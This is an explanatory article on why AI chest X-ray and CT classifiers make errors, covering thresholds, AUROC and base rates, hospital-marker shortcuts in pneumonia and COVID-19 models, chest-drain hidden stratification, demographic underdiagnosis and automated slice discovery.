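# Unexplained errors of AI in medical imaging and their effect on clinical trust, use and safety

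## How an image classifier makes an error, and what it means to diagnose one

An image classifier is a trained computer model that gives a medical image a score for each finding it covers, such as pneumonia on a chest X-ray, bleeding on a head CT scan or cancer on a tissue slide. Radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, increasingly have such models at hand. Radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, according to *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI.

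When a classifier gets an image wrong, often nobody can establish the cause. Without a known cause, a doctor who saw the classifier miss a fracture does not know how much to trust its next negative result, and the manufacturer does not know what to repair.

### From pixels to a flag

A digital chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values. Software first shrinks the grid to a fixed size. The influential pneumonia network in *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) uses 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers. Inspectra CXR, a commercial system from Thailand described in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,024 by 1,024, or just over a million. Its developers chose the larger size to keep small nodules and early tuberculosis visible.

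The numbers then pass through a neural network, which performs simple arithmetic in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. CheXNet and Inspectra CXR both build on the same 121-layer design. A last step converts each final sum into a score between 0 and 1. The first version of CheXNet produced a single score, for pneumonia, while Inspectra CXR produces nine, one per condition. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of disease, because nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that 90 out of 100 images with that score show the disease.

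A training program sets the network's weights by running labelled images through it (98,637 of them for CheXNet's pneumonia task) and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to bring the scores closer to the labels. The program measures the gap between a score *p* and its label with a penalty, which is −log *p* if the label is "pneumonia" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is not. A patient with pneumonia who scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one who scores 0.1 adds 2.3. (Rajpurkar and colleagues also counted the rarer positive cases more heavily.) Because the penalty depends only on the scores and labels, the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that lowers it, whether or not a doctor would recognise that pattern as a sign of disease. The labels also have weaknesses, since CheXNet's came from software that extracted diagnoses from written radiology reports, and every image without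 a pneumonia label counted as negative.

Suppose the X-ray scores 0.48 for pneumonia. The software flags a finding, meaning it reports it as present, only if the score is above a threshold. People choose thresholds in different ways. Chamveha and colleagues set one for each condition, using images held back from training, to balance missed findings against false alarms. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) tries values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.02 and keeps the one that gives the best average performance on diseased and healthy cases. The bone-loss classifier in *Opportunistic Bone-Loss Screening from Routine Knee Radiographs* (2026) has a deliberately low threshold of 0.44, because in screening a missed patient usually does more harm than a needless referral. A score of 0.48 would be flagged at a threshold of 0.44 but not at 0.5, so some errors can be explained by where the threshold was set.

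### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves alone. Both can be high while most flags are wrong. Take 10,000 chest X-rays, 2% of them from patients with the disease, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 180 | 20 | 200 |
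| No disease | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The classifier misses 20 patients and raises 980 false alarms. Of its 1,160 flags, 180 (about 16%) are correct. A radiologist who finds that five out of six flags are false alarms may well start to check them less carefully. Only about one in 440 unflagged X-rays is a missed case. If a higher threshold cut sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 98%, 42% of flags would be correct, but the classifier would miss 60 patients instead of 20.

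The share of correct flags also rises when the disease is more common, even if the software stays the same. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that 62.7% of the patients in its study at a single referral hospital had bleeding in the skull, and acknowledges that this may have inflated the share of correct flags. If the same percentage of patients had the disease, 94% of the flags from the classifier in the table would be correct.

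Developers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) gives an extreme example from head CT. One of the two processing pathways tested still ranked images usefully at some settings, but it scored all 242 images with a lesion at 0.19 or below, so it missed every one at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold low enough to catch them also flagged about 99% of the lesion-free images.

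A classifier's AUROC also depends on which hospital supplied the images. External validation means testing a classifier on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Inspectra CXR had a mean AUROC of 0.994 on held-out X-rays from the Bangkok hospital where it was trained and 0.970 on X-rays from 13 other Thai hospitals. This drop of 0.024 means that the share of pairs in the wrong order rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%. The training set left out portable bedside X-rays and images with blur or poor exposure, so the Bangkok figure doesn't show how well the system would do on them. Three of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes the system.

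### What an error costs depends on the job

A classifier used for triage reorders the queue. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines triage software as a device that prioritises urgent images for review and provides no other information from its analysis. For example, *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a Siemens Healthineers tool for bleeding in the head that gives the radiologist only one image with the words "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed"; a later prototype adds an outline of the bleed and a confidence score. If triage works as intended, a radiologist still reads the X-rays of the 20 missed patients in the table in their ordinary turn and can catch what the classifier missed, though the delay may harm them.

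Detection software marks places on the image that deserve a look. Diagnostic software also characterises what is there, for instance by rating how likely a lump is to be cancer. US regulations have a separate category for such tools, listed in the eCFR as *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. A classifier's error can become the doctor's error through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence one could have seen oneself. For example, a radiologist may pass over a visible tumour because the software did not mark it.

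With autonomous reading, doctors no longer read some of the cases. If the classifier in the table issued the reports for its 8,840 unflagged X-rays, 20 of them would wrongly give the all-clear, and no one would be due to look again. A developer who wants permission for this needs a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This is usually called a safety case, and good average performance is not enough to make one.

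### No faulty line of code

When ordinary software makes an error, an engineer can usually trace it to a faulty instruction, such as one that misreads a date or adds where it should subtract. A neural network's error cannot be traced this way, because the short code that multiplies and adds runs correctly whether the resulting score is right or wrong. The score depends on millions of weights that were adjusted together during training. Many of them contribute to each score, so reading their values does not explain the error. An engineer also cannot simply correct the weights behind one misclassified X-ray, because the same weights produce the scores for all the others.

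Research on radiologists' errors suggests that they, too, are often hard to explain. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the day-to-day error rate at 3–5% of reported studies. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* estimates a rate of 33% among abnormal chest examinations. Between 60 and 80% of the errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist did not notice something that is visible in retrospect. Bruno (2017), in *256 Shades of gray*, writes that the reasons for such errors are "not well established", and prints an X-ray of a swallowed coin that an experienced specialist missed twice. In an experiment that Brady describes, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lung nodule, into a chest CT. Twenty of 24 radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed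 that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Radiologists are not consistent with themselves either. At Massachusetts General Hospital three specialists read 60 abdominal CTs again, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They disagreed substantially with the earlier reports in between a quarter and a third of cases. (Brady and Bruno both cite the study, and differ over whether the higher rate was for disagreement with colleagues or with oneself.)

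Unlike a network, a radiologist can take part in an inquiry into her error. Colleagues can ask her whether the phone rang halfway through the scan or whether she trusted the previous report too much, and many departments hold regular meetings for such cases. It is unclear how much the answers explain. Brady cites a classification of 1,269 errors from one US Army medical centre in which the largest group, at 42%, is "under-reading", meaning that the abnormality was visible and the radiologist did not report it. This label describes the error but hardly explains it. Brady adds that shorter hours and fewer interruptions made a negligible difference to error rates where researchers studied them. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that doctors' errors can be explained and machines' cannot. A more solid difference is that radiologists vary, so a second reader has a fair chance of catching what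 the first one missed, whereas a second copy of the same network will normally repeat the first one's mistake on the same image, in every hospital that runs it.

### Three questions under one name

People use "error diagnosis" to mean three different things: finding out whether a particular output is wrong, which kinds of cases the classifier gets wrong, and why it gets them wrong.

Whether this output is wrong matters most to the radiologist reading the image, who has to judge it before the correct diagnosis is known. Sometimes the diagnosis is hard to establish even later. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* distinguishes a discrepancy, which is a disagreement between readings, from an error, which requires a reference standard that shows one of them to be incorrect. For many X-rays, the only standard is the judgment of other radiologists. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored four radiologists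 against one another on pneumonia, and the average was 0.387 on a scale where full agreement would be 1.

The classifier's own score helps identify its errors, but only some of the wrong outputs fall near the threshold. Researchers have struggled to improve on the score with more elaborate methods. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence measures on six sets of medical images and found that none of the advanced ones consistently beat the plain score. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (Shu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) still described existing methods as weak on subtle errors in X-rays that resemble the training data. The method in *SpatialUQ* (2026) can pick out 4.3% of a large set of chest X-rays for human review, and 58.7% of those picks are real errors,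 so reviewing them is a good use of a radiologist's time. However, they make up only a tenth of the classifier's errors, and the rest are missed unless the hospital sends many more images for review.

A hospital can also compare a classifier's answers with those of other software. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to detect bleeding on head CTs and compared their answers with those of a commercial, FDA-cleared tool whose workings they could not inspect. The tool was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. On 454 of these, at least one network gave a different answer, which could have served as a warning. On the other 138, all five gave the same wrong answer as the tool, mostly because the bleed was tiny or something else in the head looked very much like one. Where only 5% of patients had a bleed, checking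 the tool's doubtful negatives improved accuracy by 0.41% but produced false alarms on 1.4% of cases.

Answering the second question, on which kinds of case outputs go wrong, requires a collection of past cases with known answers. A slice (not to be confused with a CT slice) is a group of cases that share a property and on which the classifier may do worse than on average. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) sorted patients by how likely clinical text already made a given finding. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the classifier's AUROC was 0.848 in the quarter of patients with the lowest likelihood and 0.725 in the quarter with the highest. A hospital that knows this can stop using the tool for the weak group or have a second doctor read those images, and a developer can collect more training cases of that kind. The US rule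 for triage software, as FindLaw reproduces it in *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, also requires results broken down by features of the lesion and organ, stage of disease and imaging equipment. But someone has to think of the group or find a way to search for it, and the records have to contain the property that defines it. Even knowing that the classifier does badly on a group doesn't tell a doctor whether it is wrong about a particular X-ray.

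Knowing why outputs go wrong matters mainly to the developer, who can retrain the network, but a regulator also needs to know to judge whether an update has fixed a fault or only moved it. One recurring cause is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives the example of mammography models that learned the look of one manufacturer's images because it happened to correlate with the labels, and did worse on images from other machines. During training, using a shortcut lowers the penalty just as effectively as detecting a tumour does, and on test images from the same source it even raises the AUROC.

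The tool radiologists most often encounter for this purpose is the saliency map, a heatmap that marks the regions of the image said to have influenced the output. The same review distinguishes two easily confused properties of these maps. A map is plausible if it highlights what a doctor would expect, and faithful if it reflects what the network computed. A doctor can judge only plausibility by eye. A heatmap that highlights a corner of the film, far from the lungs, is still a reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming it requires removing or swapping the suspected feature, leaving the lungs unchanged, and checking whether the score changes.

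## Pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the hospital

In 2018 and 2020, two groups of researchers traced errors of chest X-ray classifiers to a shortcut. The networks could detect which hospital or collection an X-ray came from, and this origin predicted the diagnosis. Those networks are long out of date, but newer ones can take the same shortcut because it depends much more on how people assemble training data than on the design of the network.

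### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images or on both. They then tested each version on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, and on the Indiana images, which they had kept out of the training entirely. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

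| Trained on | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | NIH alone | Mount Sinai alone | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital, but not significantly worse in Indiana. Only 39 X-rays from Indiana showed pneumonia, so all the Indiana figures are imprecise. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of all on the pooled images, 0.931, but scored 0.815 in Indiana.

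The network's 0.815 in Indiana was slightly better than its result among Mount Sinai patients alone and well above its result among NIH patients alone, so the fall is not good evidence of a failure in Indiana. The 0.931 needs explaining, because the network ranked the patients of the two hospitals together much better than it ranked the patients of either one.

### Why it paid to recognise the hospital

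Recognising the hospital could help a classifier predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled these images also used a looser standard, counting cases where the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

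Suppose that a model ignores the lungs and reads only a marker in the corner of the film, which differs between hospitals. It gives each X-ray a score equal to the pneumonia rate that went with that marker in training. With invented numbers:

| | X-rays | With pneumonia | Score given to every X-ray | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hospital B | 3,000 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
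| A and B pooled | 4,000 | 330 | 0.30 or 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Hospital C (new, marker like B's) | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Within either training hospital, the model is useless because it gives every patient the same score. In the pooled data, however, 91% of the pneumonia patients come from Hospital A and 81% of the others come from Hospital B. If one patient is drawn at random from each group, the model ranks the pair correctly 74% of the time and ties 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.86. At a threshold of 0.1, the model has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 81% on the pooled data, which might satisfy a developer, but it misses all 100 cases at Hospital C.

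After outside review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues did the same calculation with their real data. Ranking patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

A network can only exploit this if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to show the left or right side of the body. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that this was due to subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress images.

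Training at one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

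To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the study's strongest evidence that the network used the hospital, because only the split changed. The lower Indiana figure suggests that the shortcut also made the network somewhat worse at detecting pneumonia itself, though Indiana had only 39 cases and the margins of error overlap.

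A hospital relying on the pooled result would have misjudged the workload from false alarms. The network trained on both hospitals raised false alarms on 29% of X-rays without pneumonia when its threshold was set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases in the pooled data. The rate rose to 77% in Indiana, with a threshold chosen to catch the same share of cases there.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letter in the corner

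In 2020, researchers published a series of networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Positive X-rays were scarce, and many developers took them from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Any systematic difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this arrangement. Their first dataset took its 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH hospital and its 408 positive ones from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and images from the web. Their second, which was meant to be fairer, took all its X-rays, 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive, from the region of Valencia in Spain. However, the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several,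 and the two groups were from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources, but 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data dropped from 0.995 on held-out images from their own sources to 0.70 on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

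A fall like this can have causes other than the classifier recognising the hospital, and the researchers tested some of them. One was the complexity of the networks, but simpler networks showed the same gap. Another was a difference in how visible the disease was. X-rays in scientific papers may show unusually clear signs of COVID-19. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had no visible signs on their X-rays. The gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

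The first clues came from saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letter marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published figures, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) point out that such a map can show which part of an image matters to the model but not what the model detects there. A highlighted patch at the top of the film might reflect the position of the shoulders, the exposure or something else.

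The researchers therefore trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to pass for positive ones, and vice versa. The redrawn images showed changes in the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease. They also gained or lost side markers and changed in brightness along the borders, probably because the two collections differed in how patients stood and which way the X-rays passed through them. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably switched their answers when given the redrawn images.

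Because the redrawing changed many things at once, DeGrave and colleagues changed one thing at a time as a last step. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative image, the model's output rose from the equivalent of about a one-in-a-million chance of COVID-19 to about one in two. On the positive image, it fell only from over 99.9% to just under 99%, although the change in odds was still larger than the change from any of 1,000 random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the score, but only to about 1%. The marker alone could therefore bring one negative image close to a false positive, but in the other two tests the score depended mostly on other features.

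Good results at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts in these networks. The researchers found that networks can recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex at unfamiliar hospitals too. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a shortcut based on it still works at the new one and raises the external AUROC. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

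### What the researchers had that a hospital lacks

Both groups had images from elsewhere with a known origin. Without these, the results of 0.931 and 0.992 would have looked like success. Both groups also had a suspicion to test. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where DeGrave and Janizek worked, their team reasoned in advance that the scarcity of COVID-19 data would produce this kind of confounding. Such suspicions matter because researchers can miss even conspicuous differences between images. Black and white were reversed in images from the Mount Sinai emergency department, and experienced researchers overlooked this until they had a reason to check.

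The trained networks were hard to get. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers usually publish directions for building a network, not the trained network itself. Because training involves chance, the same directions can produce many different networks. His team built and audited hundreds of them. The audit identified a problem with a way of building classifiers, but it doesn't establish which shortcuts any particular published classifier used.

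Developers were therefore best placed to act, because they could collect positive and negative cases from the same hospitals. Janizek told Physics World that changing the data had a sizable effect, while changing the network's design had a limited one. A later check of COVID-19 datasets supports the emphasis on data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to respond to one image property each. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains a shortcut based on that property. The paper reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

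The COVID-19 audit probably did not protect any patient directly. Several hospitals had installed at least one of the models in question, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent".

### Could the same be done for one patient?

The marker swap can help a doctor find out why one of these classifiers missed a patient's pneumonia, because it works on single images. Anyone who can feed the software an altered X-ray and read the score can try it, without access to the network's weights. If the score crosses the threshold when only the marker changes, the marker made the difference for this patient.

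For most errors, I.e. those without an obvious suspect, this will not work.

The doctor would have to guess the feature and then remove it without disturbing anything else. A letter in the corner is easy to replace, but the hospital's traces in the NIH images ran through most of the film, including the lungs, and nobody can remove them without also removing signs of the disease. Redrawing the whole image doesn't help, because the redrawn COVID-19 images had different lungs as well as different markers.

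A missed case is also hard to attribute to a single cause, because the score combines many influences. A patient with faint pneumonia at a hospital with a low pneumonia rate might have scored above the threshold if the shadow had been denser or the marker different. The experiments with altered disease rates explain why a network makes more errors of a certain kind, but they don't show whether the shortcut caused a given missed case. Janizek similarly told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many images.

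### Shortcuts in current chest X-ray models

Public chest X-ray datasets still contain cues that make this shortcut possible. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that identifies almost perfectly which of four widely used public datasets an X-ray comes from.

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a big image collection. They leave it unchanged ("frozen") and train only a small classifier on the numbers it produces for each image. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models by which X-rays each one places closest to a given X-ray. On average, two models shared fewer than one of the ten nearest images, and their agreement depended more on the source dataset and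 the direction of the beam than on the findings. Two radiologists also judged which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no model matched their choices significantly better than chance. Where an X-ray came from evidently affects how these models arrange images, but this doesn't establish whether a classifier built on top uses that information.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 small classifiers to successive stages of the frozen network and tracked where confidence in a diagnosis rose. For collapsed lung, the pattern at the late stages was consistent with reliance on chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. But the AUROC was only slightly higher for X-rays with drains (0.840)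 than for those without (0.812). The evidence on scanners is even weaker, because one manufacturer's machines contributed only four test images with a collapsed lung. Of five images that the researchers inspected by eye, three showed a drain despite the label "no drain". The researchers describe their findings as signs of shortcut learning, and the data hardly support a stronger claim.

Not every current classifier gets much worse at a new hospital. Inspectra CXR's AUROC stayed high at other Thai hospitals, although its sensitivity there was only 82% on average and 67% for atelectasis, a figure that Chamveha and colleagues note is based on 118 cases. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) found that some models did much better on an outside dataset than on images from their own source. It also found that repeating the last stage of training with a different random seed changed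 results more on outside data than on familiar data, so a single external AUROC, good or bad, is partly due to chance.

Researchers have made progress in training models to avoid shortcuts, mostly ones they already knew about. One standard approach randomly alters the training images, for instance by covering parts of them. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) warns that this can hide small signs of disease and doesn't specifically target the shortcut. Other methods try to identify which training images contain the shortcut and change how much weight those images have in training.

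*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a more targeted test for shortcuts. The researchers built training sets in which up to 95% of the X-rays showing fluid around the lungs were taken with the beam in the same direction. They then generated a version of each X-ray as it would look with the beam in the other direction and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. This revealed a reliance on beam direction that accuracy figures had not shown. Adding generated images to the training data reduced this reliance without making the classifier worse at detecting fluid. However, the researchers had created the shortcut themselves and knew exactly what to change.

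Most remedies change how a network represents images, so a developer working with a frozen foundation model cannot use them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) instead corrects for the difference in disease rates between images with and without the shortcut. In the two-hospital example, that would mean treating pneumonia as equally common at A and B, so that the marker no longer helps to predict it. The paper claims large improvements over all the methods compared in its experiments on chest drains, though it still calls shortcut learning an open problem. To apply the correction, a developer has to know which feature is the shortcut.

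## Searching chest X-ray data for hidden groups of errors

A developer who does not know which feature is the shortcut can search the classifier's errors for a group of patients on whom it does badly. The best-known such group is among patients with pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. A common treatment is a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, often easier than the collapsed lung.

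Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a copy of CheXNet on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and calculated results for each group. The AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a threshold that gave 50% specificity, the network detected 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of the others. The patients without drains were the ones who needed the network, because those with drains had already been diagnosed and treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

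The overall AUROC hid this because it is an average over all pneumothorax patients, and 80% of those in the test set had drains, by the researchers' count. If both groups are compared with the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUROC is the weighted mean of the two groups' AUROCs. Even if the network had been no better than chance on patients without drains, with an AUROC of 0.5, the overall figure would still have looked respectable, at 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85.

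The 80% figure is doubtful. If 80% of the cases had drains, the two published AUROCs would average 0.91, whereas the reported overall AUROC of 0.87 fits a share nearer 60%, unless the groups were compared with different healthy X-rays. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used drain labels for another sample of NIH pneumothorax cases and found drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women.

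Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, where one label covers several medically different kinds of case and nobody has recorded which is which. They also concede that the drain may not explain the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle, and radiologists often miss them too. Olesen and colleagues later found better evidence of a shortcut. Their networks gave higher scores to X-rays with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

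### Groups that hospitals do record

Checking for uneven performance is much easier when hospital records already identify the patient groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public US collections separately and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a finding whom the network labelled "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

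The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the network was biased towards classifying them as healthy rather than making more errors of both kinds. This would be expected if their scores were generally lower and a single threshold applied to everyone. A lower threshold for these groups could close the gap in missed disease, but the software would need information about which group each patient belongs to.

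The pattern did not hold in the NIH collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the figure for the over-80s rests on very few X-rays. The problem also occurs in a newer kind of model than the 2021 networks, one that learns from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of around 20% in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 for this kind of model.

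A gap between recorded groups may arise simply because one group has more of the findings that are hard to see. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels.

Networks that detect pneumothorax had long performed unequally for men and women, and training on equal numbers of both had not helped. Olesen and colleagues found that chest drains, rather than the patients' recorded sex, seem to explain the gap. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The gap in performance was statistically significant on a test set with the natural distribution of drains, but not when equal shares of men and women had drains.

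### How software searches for a slice

Slice discovery is an automated search for groups whose shared property nobody has recorded or even thought of. Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out X-rays that show a pneumothorax, and the classifier misses it in 150 of them.

The software first represents each X-ray as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Olesen and colleagues take this vector from the classifier's second-to-last layer. *Domino* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022), an influential early method, uses a separate network that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space, so the software can find the phrase closest to a group of images.

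Next it sorts the vectors into clusters. Domino also uses the correct label and the classifier's prediction at this stage, so that images end up together if they look alike and went wrong in the same way. In the notation of Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, who build on Domino, the weight of cluster *j* for image *i* is proportional to

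*P*(*S*ⱼ) × *P*(*u*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) × [*P*(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) × *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)]^γ

The first term is the cluster's share of all images. The second term measures how well the image's vector *u* fits the cluster, and the bracket measures how common the image's label *y* and prediction *ŷ* are in that cluster. The developer chooses γ, which sets how much the errors count.

Take one missed pneumothorax and two clusters of equal size, both made up entirely of pneumothorax cases. The vector fits the first cluster twice as well, but the classifier missed only 10% of the cases there, against 50% in the second. If γ is 0, the first cluster gets two thirds of the weight. If γ is 1, the weights are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second cluster gets 71%. At γ = 10, the value that Liu and colleagues use, the second gets practically all of it. (Real vectors can differ in fit by far more than a factor of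 two, which is a reason to choose a large γ.)

The software then ranks the clusters by error. In the invented example, the result might be:

| Cluster | X-rays | Missed | Share missed | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 24 | 5% | 24 |
| B | 310 | 46 | 15% | 93 |
| C | 200 | 76 | 38% | 170 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 40% | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 292 |

The developer doesn't have the last column yet. Cluster D ranks first, but that may well be due to chance. If errors fell at random, a group of ten X-rays would contain four or more misses about 5% of the time, and the chance of seeing this in at least one of 20 such groups would be 64%. Cluster C is much less likely to be due to chance, because it has 76 misses and 200 random X-rays would contain about 30.

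Even this comparison exaggerates the cluster's error rate if the software used the predictions to build the cluster, because it was then selecting for errors. A fairer test is to assign new X-rays to the clusters using only their vectors and count the misses again. Olesen and colleagues cluster without the predictions and rank each cluster by a cautious estimate of its error that accounts for its size, which lowers the rank of groups like D.

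Domino would now search for a phrase that describes cluster C. A person then has to look at the images in that cluster, notice that most of them lack a drain, and label all 1,000 X-rays for drains. Labelling only cluster C would miss 122 of the 292 X-rays without a drain, and the classifier may do better on those 122.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 groups of data, called slices, that they knew in advance. It identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings.

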